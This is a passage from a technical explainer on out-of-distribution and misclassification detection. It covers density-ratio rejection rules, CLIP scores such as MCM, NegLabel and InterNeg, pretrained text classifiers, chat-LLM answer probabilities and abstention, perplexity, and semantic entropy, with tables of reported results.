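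The rule also rejects the near-certain prediction at x = 10 in the earlier two-class example, where the density ratio is about 8 × 10¹⁷ if unfamiliar inputs cluster around 10. SIRC multiplies its two parts, so the feature score has almost no effect when the prediction is near-certain. The feature score would have to be about 21 standard deviations below average before SIRC ranked this input below an ordinary one with an MSP of 0.80. Narasimhan and colleagues note that such a product can't reproduce the optimal rule in general.

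They also give a case in which the MSP contains no information about unfamiliarity. Suppose a classifier knows nine classes, a tenth exists, and an input fits all nine equally well. If the tenth class has a probability of 10%, each known class has 10%. If it has 91%, each known class has 1%. The classifier divides by the total for the known classes, so its MSP is 1/9 in both cases.

### Estimating the density ratio

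Applying the rule requires p_out(x), which designers rarely know. Narasimhan and colleagues propose replacing the density ratio with an existing OOD score computed from familiar data, so the quality of that score limits how well the combination works.

They tested this on an ImageNet classifier with the two feature scores that Xia and Bouganis used. The test sets contained equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images. The table shows the average cost of accepted predictions over all thresholds, with an accepted unfamiliar image costing three times as much as an accepted error. Lower is better:

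| Unfamiliar images | MSP | SIRC, residual | Additive rule, residual | Additive rule, feature size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 | 0.337 |
| Colorectal (tissue) | 0.218 | 0.161 | 0.149 | 0.283 |
| Places365 | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.261 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 | 0.270 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 | 0.333 |

With the residual, the additive rule did best on five of the eight unfamiliar datasets, including the first three here, but did worse than the MSP on the other three. With the size of the feature vector, it did worse than the MSP on all eight. SIRC with the residual had smaller gains but was never more than 0.002 worse than the MSP. When nobody knows how reliable the second score is, SIRC can therefore be a better choice than the theoretically correct formula.

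The alternative is to learn the density ratio from unlabelled inputs collected while the system is in use, which mix familiar and unfamiliar images. Narasimhan and colleagues train the network with an extra output that separates this mixture from the training data, then correct for the familiar images in the mixture. In a test on CIFAR-100, only 10% of the mixture was unfamiliar images, drawn from the same source as those in the test. The learned rule reduced the cost on Places365 from 0.287 with the MSP to 0.199. When the unfamiliar images in the mixture were of a different kind from those in the test, the versions that used only familiar data often did better.

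## Does it work for image-text and language models?

The classifiers discussed so far mostly learned a fixed list of classes from labelled examples. Many large pretrained models have no such list. An image-text model can sort photographs into whatever categories a user types in, and a chat model can answer questions on almost any subject. Their training data is also so broad that few inputs are unlike all of it. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats detection with these models as a separate category, partly because the definition of OOD is changing with them.

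The usual solution is to let the task define what is in-distribution. If a user asks an image-text model to choose between "cat", "dog" and "rabbit", a photograph of an airplane is out-of-distribution, even if the pretraining data included thousands of them. If the user adds "airplane" to the list, the same photograph becomes in-distribution without any change to the model. Some models for tabular data work similarly. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) studies models that take labelled rows as input together with the new rows to classify, so the labelled rows determine what is in-distribution.

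This removes one of the obstacles that Li and colleagues described. Their network could classify cars and trucks without learning features that distinguish dogs. A broadly pretrained model probably has such features already, and the detector needs to use them.

### Matching a photograph with class names

CLIP, a widely used image-text model, learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One network turns an image into a vector, and another does the same for a text. The similarity of an image and a text is measured by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, called cosine similarity. Training raises it for matching pairs and lowers it for mismatched pairs. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a sentence for each class, such as "this is a photo of a cat", and picks the class whose sentence is most similar.

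Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, proposed using these similarities in place of logits. Their score, maximum concept matching (MCM), is the largest softmax probability over the class names:

MCM = exp(s_max/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(sₙ/τ)),

where s₁ to sₙ are the cosine similarities, s_max is the largest of them, and τ is a temperature, which they usually set to 1. The detector needs only the pretrained model and the class names.

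Suppose the names are "cat", "dog" and "rabbit", and the model compares them with photographs of a cat and a fox:

| Photograph | cat | dog | rabbit | MCM, τ = 1 | MCM, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.350 | 0.999 |
| Fox | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.339 | 0.844 |

The fox has the higher top similarity, so a detector using only that number would rate the fox as more familiar. MCM ranks the cat higher because one name fits the cat much better than the other names do.

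Cosines differ so little between names that τ = 1 is already a high temperature, and the score is close to

MCM ≈ (1 + (s_max − average similarity)/τ) / n.

The score measures how far the similarity of the best-matching class name exceeds the average, much as ODIN does with logits. The values look oddly low for probabilities. With 100 class names, Ming and colleagues' threshold was about 0.011, just above the lowest possible score of 0.010.

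The softmax helps a lot when there are many classes. On ImageNet, MCM had an average FPR95 of 42.7%, compared with 69.1% for the largest cosine similarity alone. With ordinary classifiers, however, removing the softmax often improves OOD detection on ImageNet. Ming and colleagues attribute this difference to training. Cross-entropy already pushes the correct logit far above the rest, while CLIP's training leaves the similarities close together, especially for unfamiliar images.

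They also prove that the softmax cannot raise the false positive rate if the temperature exceeds a limit, which they estimate at 0.65 in one test. This estimate is sensitive to the small gap between the threshold of 0.011 and 0.010. A threshold of 0.0106 would raise the limit to about 1.05, above the temperature they used. The improvement of nearly 23 points in FPR95 measured in that test is better evidence for the softmax than the estimated limit.

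These are their ImageNet results with a larger CLIP model, averaged over four unfamiliar datasets:

| Score | Training on ImageNet | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | none | 38.2% | 91.5% |
| MSP | last layer only | 53.7% | 85.7% |
| Energy | last layer only | 29.4% | 93.5% |

Training a last layer raised classification accuracy from 73.3% to 84.1%, but the MSP from that layer detected unfamiliar images less well than MCM did without that training. The energy score from the same layer detected them better than either. MCM's main advantage was therefore convenience, since one model could serve many tasks.

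Narrow tasks were much easier. With car models as the classes, MCM's FPR95 was 0.08%, but the unfamiliar images were plants, scenes and textures. A harder test used bird photographs in which the kind of bird was correlated with the background, and unfamiliar images with the same backgrounds, such as a boat on water. MCM's FPR95 was 5.9%, compared with 39.6% for the MSP of a CLIP model that had been fine-tuned on the bird photographs and so exposed to the misleading correlation.

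MCM is still used as a baseline. The 2025 study *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* uses it as the default score for medical images, with a temperature that depends on the dataset.

### Adding names for unfamiliar things

Adding a class to an image-text model takes only a name, so the missing "none of these" output is easy to supply. NegLabel, a later method, selects thousands of words from the dictionary database WordNet that are far in meaning from the class names. Its score is the share of the softmax total that goes to the real class names rather than to the selected words.

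In the example above, suppose the extra words include "fox", with a similarity of 0.31 to the fox photograph. At τ = 0.01, the three real names together receive only 5.6% of the probability, so the detector can reject the photograph. However, this score adds up the probabilities of all the real classes, so an even split between "cat" and "dog" counts as fully familiar. The method therefore can't flag doubt between known classes, as the MSP can.

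Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, compare MCM with newer methods on the same CLIP model, with ImageNet as the familiar data. The first two columns of results average over the four datasets that Ming and colleagues used, and the last two use the OpenOOD benchmark:

| Method | FPR95, four datasets | AUROC, four datasets | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
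| MCM | 43.9% | 90.8% | 60.1% | 84.8% |
| NegLabel | 25.4% | 94.2% | 75.2% | 94.9% |
| AdaNeg | 18.9% | 96.7% | 76.7% | 96.4% |
| InterNeg | 14.0% | 97.4% | 82.2% | 96.7% |

MCM's 60.1% on near images is poor even for a simple baseline. The MSP of an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 76.0% in OpenOOD's own results, though that network was trained on ImageNet. The near classes closely resemble ImageNet's, and class names alone give CLIP little information for telling similar classes apart.

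NegLabel can choose a negative word that is far from every class name but close to a photograph from one of those classes. For example, a picture of a triceratops matched "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than it matched "triceratops". Xu and colleagues' own method, InterNeg, instead compares candidate words with the average of 16 sample images from each class. During testing, it also converts images that look clearly unfamiliar into extra negative texts.

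Most of InterNeg's gain comes from the test images. Changing how the words are chosen lowered the FPR95 only from 25.4% to 24.1%, while adding texts made from test images lowered it further to 14.0%. Xu and colleagues list InterNeg among methods that need no training. It doesn't train the network's weights, but unlike MCM, it uses sample images from every class and learns about the unfamiliar inputs during the test.

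### CLIP's mistakes on familiar classes

MCM can also serve as a confidence score for detecting misclassifications. *ViLU* (2025) tests it on 13 labelled image datasets and finds that its performance closely follows CLIP's accuracy. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, CLIP labelled only 35.8% of the images correctly, and MCM separated its right and wrong predictions with an AUROC of 64.1%. MCM therefore tends to be least reliable where CLIP makes the most errors, and a user who types in new class names may not know in advance whether CLIP is accurate on them.

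*Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) also finds that such models tend to be highly confident in their misclassifications. Its method models the visual features of each class with a normal distribution and checks whether a new image fits its predicted class. The paper reports better error detection than earlier methods on five datasets, including ImageNet and EuroSAT, with as few as 10 training images per class. Like InterNeg, this method improves on the softmax by using examples that MCM does not use.

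### Text classifiers before and after pretraining

Text classifiers still have fixed classes, but their underlying models have changed greatly since Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments. BERT and RoBERTa are transformers trained first on large collections of unlabelled text and then on a particular task. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared them with older designs on SST-2, a set of short movie reviews labelled positive or negative.

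The unfamiliar inputs came from five sources, including newsgroup posts, image captions and text for translation. The last column gives the share of movie reviews that raise a false alarm when the threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar texts, so lower is better:

| Classifier | Accuracy on reviews | AUROC of the MSP | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (ignores word order) | 80.6% | 54.2% | 88.4% |
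| LSTM (reads words in sequence) with word2vec | 87.5% | 49.3% | 92.2% |
| Convolutional network with GloVe | 84.8% | 72.5% | 63.1% |
| BERT Base | 91.9% | 88.1% | 33.0% |
| BERT Large | 93.6% | 88.4% | 30.5% |
| RoBERTa | 95.6% | 88.7% | 43.0% |

Pretraining the whole network made far more difference than pretraining only the word vectors, such as word2vec or GloVe. The bag-of-words classifier was usually more confident about newsgroup posts than about movie reviews, so its AUROC was 17%, while RoBERTa reached 90% on the same posts.

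Better accuracy doesn't fully explain these results, since the LSTM was more accurate than the bag-of-words model but worse at detection. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that varied pretraining data and the pretraining task itself may both help, but they did not isolate the cause. One metric is not enough to judge detection, since RoBERTa has both the highest AUROC and the most false alarms of the three transformers in the table.

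The same study measured how well transformers handle covariate shift. A BERT model was trained on transcribed telephone calls to judge whether one sentence implies another. It was right on 81.4% of new telephone examples, 82.3% of examples from letters and 80.8% of examples from face-to-face conversations. Rejecting the letters as unfamiliar would have discarded predictions that were just as accurate as those for the telephone calls.

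Later studies mix these situations when they define unfamiliar text. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) trains BERT on movie reviews and counts sentiment data from other domains as near OOD and data from other tasks as far OOD. The near group is a covariate shift, because its texts are still positive or negative. Li and colleagues got chance-level results with BART, so pretraining has also not made the MSP dependable on text.

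### The probability of an answer letter

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. Users can prompt the model to answer a multiple-choice question with only a letter. It then behaves much like a classifier, and the probability of the letter it outputs serves as the MSP.

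Suppose the next-token probabilities are 60% for "A", 15% for "B", 10% for "C", 5% for "D" and 10% for all other tokens combined. The answer is "A" with an MSP of 60%. Because the softmax covers the whole vocabulary, the MSP can in principle be below 25% even with four options.

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested this on 14 chat models and about 21,400 questions, with two prompt wordings. The questions came from five datasets: ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation), MMLU (academic and professional subjects), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and WinoGrande (working out who or what a sentence refers to). When a response contained more than the answer letter, they searched it for the answer and used that token's probability.

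The table shows half of the models, with results averaged over datasets and prompts. The number in a model's name gives its size in billions of parameters:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 69.4% | 63.3% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 59.9% | 65.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 75.7% | not available |
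| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% | not available |

Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated. However, the more accurate models were generally better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones by confidence, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and ranking performance across the 14 models. Image classifiers show the same separation between calibration and ranking. The maximum logit did worse than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on 10 of the 12 models that allowed the comparison, and it also did worse at detecting misclassified images.

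Accuracy still leaves much of the variation in AUROC unexplained. SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered almost the same share of questions correctly, but their AUROCs differ by 16 points. AUROC also varied with the kind of question, averaging 71.9% on ARC-Challenge but only 57.9% on WinoGrande, even though the models' average accuracy was higher on WinoGrande than on MMLU or TruthfulQA. Plaut and colleagues suspect that AUROC was low on WinoGrande because its sentences are deliberately tricky, though GPT-4 Turbo reached 77.7% on them.

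Plaut and colleagues link the overconfidence to the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chat model. Earlier research had found that models without this fine-tuning were well calibrated. They conclude that fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty but doesn't erase it.

They then let the models abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 2. If the probabilities were calibrated, Chow's rule would put the threshold at 2/3. Because the models were overconfident, the researchers used 20 labelled questions to choose a threshold for each model. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. When a wrong answer lost only 1 point, GPT-4 Turbo gained just 0.3, since it had few errors to avoid and sometimes abstained when it was right.

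All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The correlation with accuracy suggests that stronger models should rank their answers better, but that is an extrapolation, and newer models may also be fine-tuned differently.

### Free text: length and wording

An open question has no fixed list of answers. The closest equivalent to a class probability is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities:

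p(answer) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × p(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × …

Each token's probability is at most 1, so adding tokens can only lower the product. If each token has a probability of 90%, a one-token answer scores 90%, a six-token answer 53% and a 20-token answer 12%. A threshold on this score would reject long answers because of their length.

Averaging the log probabilities removes this direct effect of length. Perplexity, a common measure in language modelling, is the exponential of the negative average, so a lower value means more confidence. But averaging can hide low confidence in the one token that matters. Suppose a model gives 30% probability to the date in a 20-token sentence and 99% to each of the other 19 tokens. The geometric mean is 93%, higher than for a sentence with 90% on every token, although the date is probably wrong.

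Wording causes a separate problem. Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital with these probabilities:

- "Canberra" 40%, "It's Canberra" 30%, "The capital is Canberra" 20%, "Sydney" 10%.

Another model gives:

- "Canberra" 40%, "Sydney" 35%, "Melbourne" 25%.

The most likely wording has a probability of 40% in both cases, but one model strongly favours Canberra and the other is undecided. Semantic entropy addresses this by measuring uncertainty over meanings. It works in four steps:

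1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group answers that mean the same thing. A second model can test this by judging whether each answer implies the other.
3. Add up the probabilities in each group, or count the share of answers that fall in it.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups.

| Score | One city, three wordings | Three cities |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the most likely wording | 0.40 | 0.40 |
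| Entropy over wordings | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.33 | 1.08 |

Ordinary entropy is higher for the more certain model, and grouping answers by meaning corrects this. The method requires several generated answers per question and a model to compare them. The score also depends on correct grouping. If the model wrongly answers "Sydney" every time, the semantic entropy is zero, so the score can't flag the mistake.

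### Token probabilities on unfamiliar documents

Summaries and translations are longer still, and a good one can take many forms. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, tested whether scores from a summarisation model can identify unfamiliar documents. The model had trained on XSum, a collection of BBC news articles. The table gives AUROCs for scores computed from the model's output:

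| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | SAMSum (chats) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 41.7% | 52.9% | 82.6% | 77.9% | 63.8% |
| Entropy | 59.8% | 76.9% | 93.4% | 87.1% | 79.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 62.7% | 87.4% | 97.1% | 97.0% | 86.0% |
| AP-OOD | 93.5% | 94.4% | 98.7% | 98.9% | 96.4% |

Perplexity was worse than chance at detecting CNN/Daily Mail articles as out-of-distribution, so the model tended to be more confident on them than on the BBC articles it was trained on. Earlier researchers had observed that such a model, given CNN articles, often wrote "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary. This may partly explain the result, because a stock sentence is easy to predict token by token and can have low perplexity even when it is useless as a summary.

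AP-OOD uses the model's hidden features. The Mahalanobis detector first averages the features of all tokens, which can cancel out what is unusual about them. For example, tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same average as tokens at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). AP-OOD instead learns how much weight to give each token in the average. On English–French translation, it reduced FPR95 only to 70.4%, from 77.1% for the best earlier result, so it is not a general solution.

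These summarisation tests measure whether a detector recognises a new source. They are evidence against perplexity as an OOD detector, but they don't show how well it ranks answers by correctness. The entropy in the table is not semantic entropy.

### Reasoning and hidden probabilities

The probability of the answer letter is a less natural confidence score when a model reasons in writing before it answers. After reasoning that favours B, the next token is almost certain to be "B", whether or not the reasoning is sound. If half of a model's attempts reach B and half reach C, each could give its final letter a probability of 99%, even though at least half of the attempts are wrong.

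The uncertainty in this example is over which argument the model produces. Sampling several complete attempts and counting the final answers would reveal it, but the model would have to generate the full reasoning each time. Plaut and colleagues told their models to give only the letter, so their AUROCs don't show how well the letter's probability detects wrong answers after written reasoning.

The scores a user can compute also depend on what the service returns. OpenAI's interface returned token probabilities for its two models but no logits, so maximum-logit results are missing for both. If a service returns only text, a user can't compute the MSP, perplexity or any other score that needs token probabilities. The version of semantic entropy that counts sampled answers still works, because it needs only the text.
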